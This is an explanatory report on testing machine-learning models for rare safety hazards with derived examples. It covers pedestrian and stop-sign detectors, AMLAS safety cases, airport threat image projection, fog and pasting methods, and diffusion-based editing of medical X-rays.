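# Adding derived examples to an existing dataset to test a model on a rare hazard

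## What the practice is and why ordinary test sets miss rare hazards

Adding derived examples to an existing dataset is a way to test a machine-learning model on a rare scenario, a hazardous situation that can happen in use but is almost absent from that dataset. The existing dataset, called the base dataset, usually consists of camera or scanner recordings from ordinary operation. Testers create extra test cases of the rare scenario, called derived examples, by editing existing recordings, running a simulation, or staging the event and recording it. They then run the model on these examples and look at how often and where it fails.

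The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work, which for a car means the roads, the weather and the light. Engineers of automated vehicles call it the operational design domain. A rare scenario lies inside this domain, so the system has to cope with it however seldom it happens. A safety requirement is a checkable statement of what the model must do so that the larger system stays safe. For example, a detector may be required to miss no more than a given share of the pedestrians within braking distance.

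### Four cases in twenty thousand

Suppose, for example, that a team has a pedestrian detector, a model that marks people in images from a car's camera, and a base test set of 20,000 dashcam frames. The team is worried about a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk. If this appears in 1 of every 5,000 frames, the test set should contain about 4 such frames. It contains exactly 4, each from a separate incident. The safety requirement allows the detector to miss at most 5% of these children.

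The overall score barely shows whether the detector handles this hazard. If it misses all 4 children, the share of frames it handles correctly falls by 0.02 percentage points, too little for a developer watching the average to notice.

Testing on the 4 frames alone gives little information about the detector's true miss rate. Suppose the detector finds every child, so the observed miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m and the incidents are independent, the chance of finding all four is (1 − m)⁴. The usual one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this chance is 5%. Setting (1 − m)⁴ = 0.05 gives m = 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%, so a detector that misses half of such children could still get a perfect score on the real cases.

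The 4 frames also make a poor pass/fail test. A single miss is a 25% miss rate, so a detector can pass only if it misses none. A detector that misses exactly 5% of children, and so meets the requirement, would pass 81% of the time, and the team would wrongly reject it in about one test out of five. A detector that misses 30% of children would still pass 24% of the time.

In principle, the team could solve this by recording more. With no misses, it would need 59 separate incidents to bring the upper bound down to 5%, which means roughly 295,000 frames at a rate of 1 in 5,000. If the requirement allowed only 0.1% missed, the team would need nearly 3,000 incidents and some 15 million frames. That data would still cover only one scenario. Nobody can ethically arrange more of these incidents, because each involves a child walking in front of a car.

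### AMLAS and its three datasets

Researchers at the University of York have worked out where added data belongs in a larger safety argument. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set out a method for building a safety case in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The journal version, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), uses a stop-sign detector as its worked example. The method has six stages, in which engineers decide which of the system's safety requirements apply to the model, translate them into terms that suit machine learning, assemble data, train the model, verify it, and check it inside the complete system. A problem at any stage can send them back to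 an earlier one. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples, such as image classifiers, and the journal version mostly leaves out large language models.

The third stage, data management, yields three datasets. The development team trains and tunes the model on the development data. (This includes what machine-learning papers call the validation set, a name that can be confusing.) The same team uses the internal test data to compare candidate models and pick one. Nobody runs a model on the verification data, which the developers have not seen, until the team considers the model fit for release. In the invented example, the 20,000 dashcam frames and whatever the testers add to them are verification data.

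Hawkins and colleagues ask the people who gather verification data to try to make the model fail in ways that could realistically occur in use. Data from normal operation is a poor source of such cases because difficult conditions seldom occur together. Their example is a car driving with its high beams on in fog and rain, on an icy road, with another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. This situation is within the operating domain, but a dataset meant to represent normal driving will almost certainly lack it. They also note that it isn't feasible to collect data on a young child crossing in front of a fast-moving car.

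Hawkins and colleagues call for added data wherever a team cannot gather enough real-world samples, because collection would be too dangerous or expensive or because the real system does not exist yet. They allow two kinds. The team can derive new samples from ones it already has, for example by photographing an object under one light and computing how it would look under many others, or by rotating a chest X-ray in one-degree steps to test whether a cancer classifier still classifies it correctly. The team can also collect samples from a stand-in for the real thing, such as a simulator. This report uses "derived example" for both kinds.

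Both kinds need justification. A simulation always simplifies, so Hawkins and colleagues expect the team to identify where it differs from reality and to show that the differences do not matter for safety. They also want a data generation log that records what the team made, how, and why it thought the result was close enough to reality.

### Adding data to train and adding data to test

Many developers associate augmentation with training, where they flip, blur and recolour images to improve the model by training it on more varied examples. A tester can use the same operations to measure how good the model already is. In their review *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) call synthetic data an "enabler" when it improves a model and a "probe" when it helps people examine one. They judge the second use to be considerably less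 explored.

Training images and test images have to meet different standards. A training image is useful if the model does better on real photographs afterwards, whatever the image looks like. Developers even train on pairs of photographs laid over each other, one at 70% strength and the other at 30%, which no road camera would ever record. Hofmeijer and colleagues point to several studies in which more variety in the synthetic training images often helped models on real images more than greater realism did. A test image has no such later check, and its result goes straight into the count of hits and misses, so it has to fairly represent a case that could really happen.

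The stop-sign example from Paterson and colleagues shows both uses. Their imagined team finds too few images with heavy rain, so it adds synthetic ones to cover the whole operating domain. Later, for verification, the team wants images that combine fog, an obscured sign and low light, which experts expect to be hard for the model. If it cannot get real photographs of that combination, it alters existing ones.

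In the invented pedestrian example, the testers add 600 derived images to the 20,000 frames by making 20 variants of each of 30 recorded street scenes. If the developers trained the detector on those 600 images, it might well improve, but its score on them would then be little evidence of how well it detects children it has never seen.

### A precedent at the airport

Airports have tested people in this way for a quarter of a century. Threat image projection, or TIP, is software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) covered its arrival at checkpoints in the United States under the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A screener who spots a weapon presses a button, and the software reveals whether it inserted the image. If it did not, the security team treats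 the weapon as real. Airports use TIP because real bombs and guns are so rare in daily screening that there is almost nothing to score a screener on, and because people get worse at spotting things they seldom see. European Union rules dating from 2015 required that the screener get no warning and that the system store each screener's responses. They also allowed a second form, in which the system shows a complete X-ray image of a bag with the threat already inside. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), systems that project single items typically do so into 1% to 4% of bags. Because TIP trains screeners while it measures them, its scores can be hard to interpret. At the European airport that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose over four years, but they could not tell how much of the rise came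 from greater skill and how much from familiarity with the images.

### Finding failures and estimating a failure rate

A tester may add derived examples either to find failures or to estimate how often the model would fail in use. A set of images that is good for one aim can be bad for the other.

Testers looking for failures can make the images as difficult as the operating domain permits, without matching how often each condition occurs there. One plausible image in which the detector misses the child is enough to show a failure. Derived examples suit this search because testers can change one thing and hold everything else fixed, so that if only the light has changed, the light explains any drop in performance. Hofmeijer and colleagues consider this control a main advantage of synthetic test data. Paterson and colleagues outline a test in which testers thicken the fog until a stop-sign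 detector falls below its required score, then check whether the roads in question ever get that foggy. If testers find no failures, however, they have learned only about the cases they tried.

To estimate a rate, testers also need derived images that are about as hard as the real cases. The mix of conditions must match the mix in use, or the testers must reweight the results. They also need to count independent cases correctly, since 20 variants of one scene are not 20 independent cases. For the invented detector, suppose that oncoming headlights shine into the camera in half of the 600 images, and that the detector misses 60 of those 300 and none of the rest. Its miss rate on the added set is 10%, twice what the requirement allows. But if headlights shine into the camera in only one real incident out of ten, the same results imply a miss rate of 2% in use, which is within the limit.

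Combining the original and derived images into one score would be even worse. A child at dusk appears in 604 of the 20,600 combined frames, or 2.9%, compared with 0.02% on the road, so the average score would not reflect how the model performs on any real road.

Generated data may still be useful for estimating performance. Hofmeijer and colleagues discuss work by van Breugel and colleagues in which generated test data estimated performance on small subgroups better than scarce real data did. They also warn that conclusions from synthetic tests depend on how representative and faithful the simulation is.

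Safety requirements in AMLAS are often rates. The one for the stop-sign detector requires correct detection in 95% of frames in which a stop sign stands within 80 metres. That figure is meant to follow from how many missed signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable and how many signs the car will meet. But Paterson and colleagues expect verification data to over-represent the problematic cases, so the detector's score on that data is not its detection rate in use. The score would err on the safe side if the added cases were harder than those met in use, but no one can be sure that they are.

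At the airport, projected items seem to have been easier to catch than real ones. Buser and colleagues compared about 1.2 million TIP events with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on TIP also did better in the covert tests, so TIP scores helped identify who was good at the job. Overall, though, screeners caught 79% of the covert items and a larger share of the projected ones. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting someone with a TIP score of 90% to catch 90% of actual threats. The covert tests are not a random sample of real smuggling either, since the airport chose the items and hiding places, so the 79% applies only to those tests.

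The reasons the projected items were easier to detect are only partly clear. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 TIP images from one airport. By their ratings, 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, and in interviews screeners gave the example of a gun lying on top of a small purse. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) found that screeners detected items more easily when the items lay at an odd angle to everything around them. The researchers calculated that removing this flaw would have raised the airport's miss rate only slightly, from 11.7% to 12.8%.

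The FAA saw the need for a direct comparison at the outset. In *Test and Evaluation Plan for the Laboratory Validation of X-ray Threat Image Projection*, Monichetti and Snyder (2000) planned to give screeners real threat items, projected ones and complete pre-recorded bags, and to compare hits, misses and false alarms across the three.

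## Turning a hazard into a specification for the added examples

Before anyone makes a derived example, the testers need to write down what they will make and which result will count as a pass. They first name the event that could hurt someone and work out what the model has to do to prevent it. They then list the conditions that make the model's task harder or easier, and look for combinations of those conditions that the base dataset lacks. Each such combination is called a cell, for example a partly hidden child at dusk, 25 to 50 metres away. Finally, the testers choose which cells to fill and set the pass mark.

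### From a stopping distance to requirements on the data

In *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, Gauerhof, Hawkins and colleagues (2020) worked through much of this for a self-driving car. They began with a requirement on the whole car, that it must stop at a crossing if a pedestrian is crossing. The operating domain was British roads in daylight and changeable weather. To keep the case simple, they assumed that people cross only at the crossing. Their study therefore doesn't cover a child stepping out between parked cars at dusk, because the child is away from the crossing and it is no longer daylight.

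The car can stop in time only if the detector finds the pedestrian early enough. Gauerhof and colleagues assumed a top speed of 60 km/h and comfortable braking that slows the car by about 20 km/h each second on a damp road. They put the stopping distance at around 50 metres, so at that distance the detector has to identify anyone on the crossing or within a metre of it.

The 50 metres is hard to reproduce from those assumptions. A car that loses 20 km/h per second stops from 60 km/h in three seconds and covers about 25 metres. The other 25 metres could allow for the time the system needs to reach a decision, which would be about a second and a half at that speed, but the paper does not break the figure down. A longer distance is the cautious choice for the car. The distance also determines how far away the pedestrians in the test images must stand, so testers should keep the calculation with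 the requirement.

Gauerhof and colleagues added two more limits. The detector may miss a pedestrian in no more than 1 frame in 5, and it must place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position. They tolerate some missed frames because the car's computer may not have time to find every object in every frame, and because the next component ignores a change that lasts for a single frame. However, the first limit is ambiguous. If "1 in 5" is an average, then at the camera's 30 frames a second the detector could miss six frames in a row each second and still comply, even though the next component would not ignore a gap that long. If the limit applies to every run of five frames, six misses in a row would violate it.

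A requirement has to be precise enough that two people would agree on whether a dataset meets it. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a requirement for 10,000 fully annotated images. A dataset of 11,000 images fails it if only 9,500 are annotated.

From the limits on the detector, Gauerhof and colleagues derived 14 requirements on the data, in four groups:

- Relevance: the images show roads from a driver's viewpoint, with crossings and pedestrians of the kinds found in Britain, through a camera like the car's own.
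- Completeness: they include enough variety in weather, light, pedestrians, distance and partial concealment, as well as the effects of faults such as a scratched lens.
- Accuracy: each labelled box contains the whole pedestrian and is at most 10% larger in any dimension than it needs to be.
- Balance: no relevant class or feature is under-represented.

Each of these requirements comes from something the car has to do. If a labelled box cut off a pedestrian's arm, for example, a detector could seem to locate that person to within 50 cm when it had not.

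### What the JAAD dataset lacked

Gauerhof and colleagues then checked JAAD, a public dataset of driving videos from North America and Eastern Europe, against these requirements. JAAD included children, a man pushing a buggy, snow, rain and some partly hidden pedestrians. It had no British crossings, and so no pelican crossings, where pedestrians press a button to stop the traffic. It also lacked fog, sunset light, running pedestrians, people with disabilities, a range of skin colours, and people with umbrellas or waterproof jackets. None of the videos showed the effects of sensor faults. Most of the pedestrians were very close to the car, although the requirement concerns people 50 metres away.

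The detector Gauerhof and colleagues trained on JAAD was weak in the same area. They measured its log-average miss rate, which averages the share of missed pedestrians over a range of false-alarm levels. The rate was 7.5% for fully visible pedestrians 200 to 400 pixels tall and 46.8% for those 50 to 75 pixels tall. It reached 62.2% when more than three quarters of the person was hidden. Pedestrians look smaller the farther away they are, so these results suggest that the detector performs poorly at the distance that matters for stopping. They could not check the limit of 1 missed frame in 5 because they had no system for tracking detections from frame to frame.

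They had not expected JAAD to support a safety case for their crossing, and they concluded that it could not. The average score alone would not have revealed most of these gaps, because a detector's failures in fog cannot lower its score on a dataset that contains no fog.

### How cells multiply

Checking one condition at a time, as in the JAAD check, is only a start, because a dataset may include fog and children but no child in fog. The number of combinations grows quickly as conditions are added. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that sorts road signs into 43 classes. With 7 times of day, 7 kinds of weather and 8 levels of concealment, there are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A test set of 20,000 images spread evenly over them would have little more than one image for each.

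The list of possible combinations of conditions is long even for one kind of sign. For their stop-sign detector, Paterson and colleagues vary rain, fog and the angle of glare over four levels each, and ambient light, concealment of the sign and damage to it over three levels each. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, and one more condition with three levels would triple the number.

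The count depends partly on how the team divides each quantity into bands. Concealment is continuous, but Hawkins and colleagues divide it into eight levels and Paterson and colleagues into three. Narrow bands leave most cells empty, while a wide band can hide a weakness at one end. Hawkins and colleagues want a team to justify its bands. They accept that most practical systems will never have data in every cell, so they ask the team to find the empty cells and explain why each is tolerable.

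### Choosing which cells to fill

Severity is a good place to start, because errors that count the same in a score can differ greatly in their consequences. Hawkins and colleagues compare reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph with reading it as 70 mph. The team must also consider how likely the model is to fail in a cell and whether the driver or another part of the car could then prevent harm.

Experts can suggest cells that would not rank highly in any table. Paterson and colleagues ask them which combinations are hard for human drivers and which have caused trouble for autonomous systems already in service. Incident records are another source. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) covers a method that converts accident data, field trials and studies of everyday driving to one format, then derives test cases from them. However, records of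 ordinary accidents mostly show where human drivers fail, and a camera model may fail where people have no difficulty.

Experts and records both leave gaps, so testers also use pairwise testing, a systematic method from software testing. Every value of one condition appears at least once with every value of each other condition, which takes far fewer tests than filling every cell. In a small example in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 9 of the 34 valid test cases cover every pair. The stop-sign table has 1,728 cells, but 25 well-chosen images could cover every pair of values if every combination can occur.

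The case for small combinations comes from experience with software. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that testers can find more than 90% of software failures by testing combinations of two to four inputs. The paper also notes that some faults may appear only with larger combinations, and recommends adding random tests. The figure may not apply as well to image models, whose outputs can change sharply with slight changes in the weather.

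Pairwise testing can also miss the hazard that prompted the test. For example, a set with images of a child at dusk, a half-hidden adult at dusk and a half-hidden child at noon covers all three pairs, but it has no image of a half-hidden child at dusk. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues (2025) sensibly propose covering small combinations across the whole operating domain and larger ones only where safety depends on them.

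A test set chosen for coverage will not give the model's failure rate in use, because its mix of conditions is different. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (2024) reports an experiment with sets that covered every combination of two, three or four conditions. None of the sets reproduced the quality figures that the model's developer had given.

### Too little data or a confirmed weakness

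Once the team has chosen its cells, it needs a rule for deciding whether the model is good enough in each. Moustafa and colleagues, who are mostly at Bosch, propose one. Let o be a cell, s the model's performance there and τ the target. The model is acceptable in that cell if

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

With α set at 0.05, the team must be at least 95% sure that performance in the cell reaches the target.

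The invented pedestrian detector could fail this rule either because the team has too few incidents or because the detector misses too many children. Let s be the share of children it detects and τ be 95%, and suppose that before the test the team considers every detection rate equally likely. If the detector then finds the child in all four real incidents, the probability that its true rate is at least 95% is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, so it does not meet the rule. If the team instead had 100 independent incidents and the detector missed 20 of them, the probability would be practically zero.

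Moustafa and colleagues call the result from four incidents a data gap, because there is too little evidence for a reliable estimate. The remedy is to test more cases. The result from 100 incidents is a confirmed performance gap, and the remedy is a better model. A team that confuses the two may retrain an adequate detector, or keep collecting images when it already has enough evidence. In some cells neither remedy will help much. If a van hides all but a child's hand, the image may be ambiguous, and more images like it won't resolve the ambiguity.

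Moustafa and colleagues present a concept and report no experiments, so their work doesn't show how well the split works in practice. The rule also assumes that the test cases are representative. If they are derived examples, the rule gives confidence only about performance on images of that kind, which may not carry over to real children.

### Stop signs in snow and railway tracks in fog

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tried out a process for improving an existing test set. The team picks a measure of data quality, such as the share of label pairs that the dataset contains, and identifies the kind of defect it could reveal. If the dataset falls short on that measure, the team adds examples and checks whether the model performs worse on them. Sahu and Carlan take a drop in performance as a sign that the additions are useful. The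 team can then repeat the process with a different measure.

Sahu and Carlan's stop-sign model missed 3.3% of signs in a German test set that had no snow. When they added artificial snow to the images, the model missed 32.6%. They also tested a model that marks the track in pictures taken from trains and trams. Its test set contained 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, but the list of labels included sunny, rainy and cloudy weather and left out fog. When they added artificial fog, the model's score for how well the areas it marks overlap with the true ones fell from 57.7% to 43.9%.

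The railway result is the more instructive of the two because its 99.7% coverage figure left out an entire kind of weather. Coverage is measured only against the listed conditions, so a hazard missing from the list cannot lower it. Sahu and Carlan also point out that a single image is enough to mark a combination of conditions as covered.

Sahu and Carlan's test of usefulness is less convincing. A drop in performance may mean that the new examples expose a real weakness, but an unrealistic image will also lower the score. In the stop-sign study, they altered images to trigger patterns of activity inside the network that the original test set had not triggered, and the model missed 98.3% of the signs in them. We can't tell from the miss rate whether the model has a serious weakness or the images are unlike anything a car would meet. Sahu and Carlan say that a team should filter suggested combinations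 by how likely they are in real life, and they give the example of sunshine with snow and a rainbow. If the team then keeps only the examples that lower the score, the set may still be good for finding failures, but its miss rate will be too high because of how the examples were chosen.

### When to record real cases instead

Sahu and Carlan altered images because they lacked the resources to collect new ones. For a real project, they recommend collecting data on a test track or in operation, and they leave open whether synthetic test data can replace it. Gauerhof and colleagues similarly suggest that synthetic images could partly make up for the missing British crossings if they were very close to real ones, but that filming British crossings might be better.

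British crossings, umbrellas and most fog are common, and filming them is safe. If a base dataset lacks them, probably nobody recorded in the right place or season. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) sets out a procedure for filling such gaps. The team derives the scenarios it needs, checks which ones existing datasets cover, and chooses recording locations and conditions for the rest. It repeats the check after each round of recording until coverage is adequate.

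Staging is an option between filming normal traffic and editing images. Testers can act out some events involving pedestrians on closed proving grounds, with monitoring and emergency stops. *SSP* (2026) lists the track layout, the equipment, the safety rules and the need to reset the scene after every run as limits on staging. A proving ground is therefore better suited to confirming a few important cases than to filling hundreds of cells.

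Often only part of a scene is dangerous. In the invented example, the team can safely film streets with parked cars at dusk, and should, because real light and streets are hard to imitate. Only the child in the path of a moving car has to come from editing, simulation or staging.

### Fixing the pass mark

Hawkins and colleagues suggest basing an acceptable level of risk on the performance of an existing system, published standards, or the judgement of experts and users who know the setting. For stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest a comparison with a careful and competent human driver. The team then has to express that level as something it can measure on images, and it can get this step wrong. Paterson and colleagues combine their limits on missed signs, false detections and position errors into one target, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. They then need to show that a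 model which reaches 0.90 also satisfies the three original limits, because in a combined score a good result on one measure can offset a poor result on another.

The team should decide how to judge the results before the test, because people could argue over almost any result afterwards. Suppose the detector misses 20% of hazards under oncoming headlights and none elsewhere. A team that judges each condition separately would reject it, while a team that weights the results by how often headlights occur would accept it. Either rule might be defensible, but a team that chooses after seeing the results will be tempted to pick the rule its detector passes.

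The testers also need to specify the detector's settings. Most detectors attach a confidence score to each box and report only the boxes above a threshold. If the testers lower the threshold, the detector will miss fewer children, but the car will also brake for more shadows.

### The specification for the pedestrian detector

In the invented example, the car travels at up to 50 km/h on streets with parked cars. If it slows by 20 km/h per second, as Gauerhof and colleagues assume, it needs about 17 metres to stop. Half a second for the system to react adds 7 metres, for a total of 24. The team rounds this up and requires the detector to find any child between 25 and 50 metres away.

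The team then lists the conditions that vary: three kinds of light, three of weather, adult or child, three levels of concealment, three distance bands, and oncoming headlights or none. These give 324 combinations, or cells. The team picks four, all with a partly hidden child at dusk in dry weather, 25 to 50 metres away. In these cells the outcome would be severe and there is little time to react, and the base dataset has only 4 frames across all four.

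| Item | Specification (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The car hits a child who steps out between parked cars at dusk |
| Requirement on the detector | Miss at most 5% of such children at 25 to 50 metres |
| Conditions held fixed | Dusk, no rain or fog, cars parked along the kerb, one child |
| Conditions varied | Oncoming headlights: no or yes. Part of the child hidden: less than half, or half and more |
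| Source scenes | 30 recorded dusk scenes without a child, each from a different street, none of them in the development data or internal test data |
| Derived examples | 20 per scene: 5 children, differing in height, clothing and posture, in each of the 4 cells. 600 in total, 150 per cell |
| What counts as a miss | No pedestrian box whose overlap with the child's labelled box is at least half of the area the two boxes cover together |
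| Detector settings | The release version, with the confidence threshold it will have in the car |
| Pass mark | At most 5% missed in each cell, which means no more than 7 of 150 |
| Reporting | Separate results for the derived examples, the 4 real frames and the rest of the base dataset, each miss rate with its 95% upper bound |

The team chose to apply the 5% limit to each cell so that good results without headlights cannot offset bad results with headlights. The specification uses the upper bound because an observed miss rate below 5% does not by itself meet Moustafa and colleagues' rule.

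The specification leaves out rain, full darkness and groups of children, so a pass would give no evidence of how the detector handles them. It also leaves out children who appear less than 25 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car could not stop for them with that braking even if the detector worked perfectly, so their safety depends on the car braking harder or driving more slowly past parked cars.

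## Making the examples from images, scans and recorded drives

The specification for the pedestrian detector lists what the 600 images must show but not how to make them. Testers can use five main methods: computationally alter the weather or light, paste an object into a picture, have a generative model repaint part of it, rebuild a recorded drive in three dimensions and move the vehicles, or simulate or stage the whole event.

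The methods differ in how much of the original recording they keep and where the label comes from. If the street, the light and the camera noise are real, the testers only have to justify the part they changed. A wrong label does more harm than a missing picture, because it can lower the detector's score for a correct answer.

### Computing fog and other conditions

Fog is the easiest condition to compute because its optics are simple. The light that reaches a pixel comes partly from the object, weakened on the way, and partly from the fog, which scatters daylight into the lens:

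I = J t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−β d)

Here I is the brightness of the pixel in fog, J its brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object in metres, and β the density of the fog. The quantity t is the share of the object's light that gets through. Visibility is roughly the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β, so β = 0.03 means a visibility of 100 metres.

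Suppose a child in a dark coat stands 50 metres away in front of a wall. On a scale from 0 to 255, the coat has a brightness of 40, the wall 90 and the fog 200. With β = 0.03, t is 0.22, so the coat's brightness rises to about 164 and the wall's to about 175. The difference between them shrinks from 50 to 11. At 25 metres, the difference would be 24.

To apply the formula, testers need the distance to whatever each pixel shows. They can get it from a laser scanner or a second camera on the recording car, or have a model estimate it from the picture. The remaining arithmetic takes very little computation per image. Objects keep their positions in the image, so the original labels still apply.

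The faults arise partly because the formula assumes that daylight brightens the fog evenly, while at dusk headlights and street lamps make it glow in patches. A picture taken in sunshine also keeps its hard shadows, which a foggy street would not have, and errors in the distances leave bright or dark rims around objects. Other conditions are harder to compute. For example, darkening a daytime picture doesn't switch on the street lamps or add the noise that cameras produce in poor light. In the invented example, the method also needs daylight pictures of children stepping out, since changing the weather or light cannot add a child.

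A formula also suits the test that Paterson and colleagues outline, in which testers thicken the fog until the stop-sign detector falls below its required score. In their curve, which is illustrative rather than measured, this happens once the fog level passes 0.5. That level is hard to interpret until it is converted to metres of visibility, which is easy with the formula above because visibility can be calculated directly from β.

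Testing fog levels in steps can skip over a failure between two steps, since a detector may miss a sign at one level and detect it again in thicker fog. Paterson and colleagues suggest DeepCert, a tool that can prove for each image in the verification data that no fog below a certain level makes the model misclassify it. The proof covers every level in that range, but only for those images and for fog as the formula describes it, so it doesn't apply to real fog that behaves differently.

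The team also has to decide how dense to make the fog. At a visibility of 50 metres, the coat and the wall in the example differ by 2 or 3 brightness levels out of 255. The label still records a child there, but probably no driver would see one, so a miss would be due more to the fog than to a weakness in the detector.

### Pasting an object into a picture

If the hazard is an object missing from the scene, testers can cut it out of another picture and paste it in. They trace its outline, scale it, place it, and blend its edges into the background. Each pixel along the edge becomes a mixture, αF + (1 − α)B, where F is the object's colour, B is the background's, and α falls from 1 to 0 over a pixel or two. Without blending, the object has a hard outline that no lens would produce.

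An object of height H at distance Z from the camera appears fH/Z pixels tall, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels, a child 1.1 metres tall appears 66 pixels tall at 20 metres and about 26 at 50 metres.

The child's feet also have to be at the right height in the image. If the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road, a person's feet appear 34 pixels below the horizon at 50 metres and 67 pixels below it at 25 metres. If a tester scales the child for 50 metres but places the feet for 25, the child looks 55 centimetres tall.

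The testers know exactly where they put the object, so the label is precise, even for a child half hidden by a van. They paste the child first and the van's outline over it, so they know the full extent of the child's body, whereas someone labelling a real photograph would have to guess it.

Light is harder to get right. A child filmed at noon looks wrong in a street at dusk, and one without a shadow at the feet seems to float. *Augmented Reality Meets Computer Vision* (2017), a paper on adding objects to driving images, uses two fish-eye cameras on the roof of the recording car to capture light from all directions. It calls these panoramas key to making the result photorealistic. Ordinary dashcam recordings don't include such panoramas, so testers usually have to look for cut-outs filmed in similar light.

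Wang and Su (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems*, pasted objects into photographs on a large scale with a tool called MetaOD. If someone adds a bird to an empty part of a photograph of two elephants, a detector should still find both elephants. MetaOD compares the detector's output before and after the paste, ignores its output for the new object, and counts an error if anything else has appeared, vanished or clearly moved. The testers need no labels because the output for the original photograph serves as the reference.

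Wang and Su cut 5,843 objects out of 1,000 photographs and kept the largest tenth. For each of 500 other photographs, their tool chose cut-outs that resembled the objects already there, resized them to match, and placed them nearby without overlap. They chose nearby positions because, in an earlier small trial, pasting near an existing object caused 2,529 errors, compared with 1,454 for random positions.

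The test covered eight detectors, including commercial services from Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Of 292,206 pictures, 38,345 (13%) caused an error, and every detector had an error rate of at least 10%. In one street scene, a detector stopped detecting a cyclist and several cars after the tool added a vehicle. The test cost about $540 and took 613 hours of processing, or less than a fifth of a cent and about 8 seconds per picture.

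MetaOD put objects where they were likely to cause errors, and whenever a picture caused one, it made further pictures from it, so the 13% is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. MetaOD can also count an improvement as an error. If the detector reported a bird that wasn't there in the original picture and stopped reporting it after an object was pasted in, MetaOD marks the change as a failure.

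For the pedestrian detector, the more serious limit is that MetaOD does not score the pasted object. Wang and Su left it out because unnatural blending could affect how a detector treats it. The team wants to score the pasted child in the 600 derived images, so the blending has to be much better than MetaOD needs. The team also has to size each child according to distance, whereas MetaOD uses the average size of similar objects in the picture.

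Testers can avoid some of these problems by moving an object that is already in the picture, because the same camera recorded it in roughly the right light. *SafeAug* (2025) describes a method that finds vehicles in real driving images, estimates their distance and shifts them closer to make the scene more dangerous. The method is meant for training data. In a test, enlarging a vehicle could cause problems, because a small, blurred car stays blurred at twice the size.

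### Repainting part of an image

A diffusion model is a generative model trained to remove noise from pictures. It can produce a new picture from pure noise and a text description by removing the noise in many small steps. To edit an existing picture, testers add noise to it and have the model remove that noise, guided by a text prompt. They usually draw a mask that outlines the region to change.

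Such a model has habits from its training data. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, by inserting a tube called a chest drain. The two often appear together in X-rays, so a model that has to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain as well. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, prevent this with two masks, one for the region that must change and one for the region that must stay the same. At each step, the model's estimate of the noise to remove is

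ε = ε₀ + w m (ε₁ − ε₀)

where ε₀ is its estimate without the text, ε₁ its estimate with the text, and m is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside. The weight w is 15, so the text steers the picture strongly inside the mask and not at all outside. After each step, RadEdit restores the original content of the region that must stay. Everything in neither mask may change slightly, which avoids a visible seam.

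Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test whether medical models recognise a disease or something that goes along with it. They trained one classifier on chest X-rays in which all the COVID-19 cases came from one collection and all the others came from a second. Such a classifier can score well by telling the collections apart, for example by the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. They then erased the signs of COVID-19 from X-rays in the first collection, leaving the rest of each image unchanged, which gave them 2,774 images without the disease. The classifier was right on 99.1% of the real test images but only 5.5% of the edited ones.

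The second experiment concerned patients who have a drain but no longer have a pneumothorax. A model that detects the drain instead of the disease can't be used to tell whether such a patient has recovered. The real test set contained only 16 such cases. Pérez-García and colleagues made 628 more by editing out the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. The model's accuracy was 93.3% on the real test set and 17.9% on the edited images.

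To check whether the editing had spoiled the images, Pérez-García and colleagues ran a second model in each experiment, trained on data less likely to teach it the shortcut. In the COVID-19 experiment, this model scored 74.4% on the real images and 76.0% on the edited ones, which is good evidence that the edits did little harm. In the drain experiment, its score fell from 93.7% on the real images to 81.7% on the edited ones. They attribute the fall to a milder form of the same bias, but flaws in the editing could have contributed. Some of the fall in both models' scores may also come from the mix of cases, since the edited set contains only hard cases and the real set contains very few.

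The labels in these two experiments come from the editing instruction. An image is labelled disease-free because the testers told the model to remove the disease, so the label is wrong if any disease remains. RadEdit filters out bad edits with a score that compares the change in the image with the change in the text. That score also comes from a model, and Pérez-García and colleagues warn that it may be biased.

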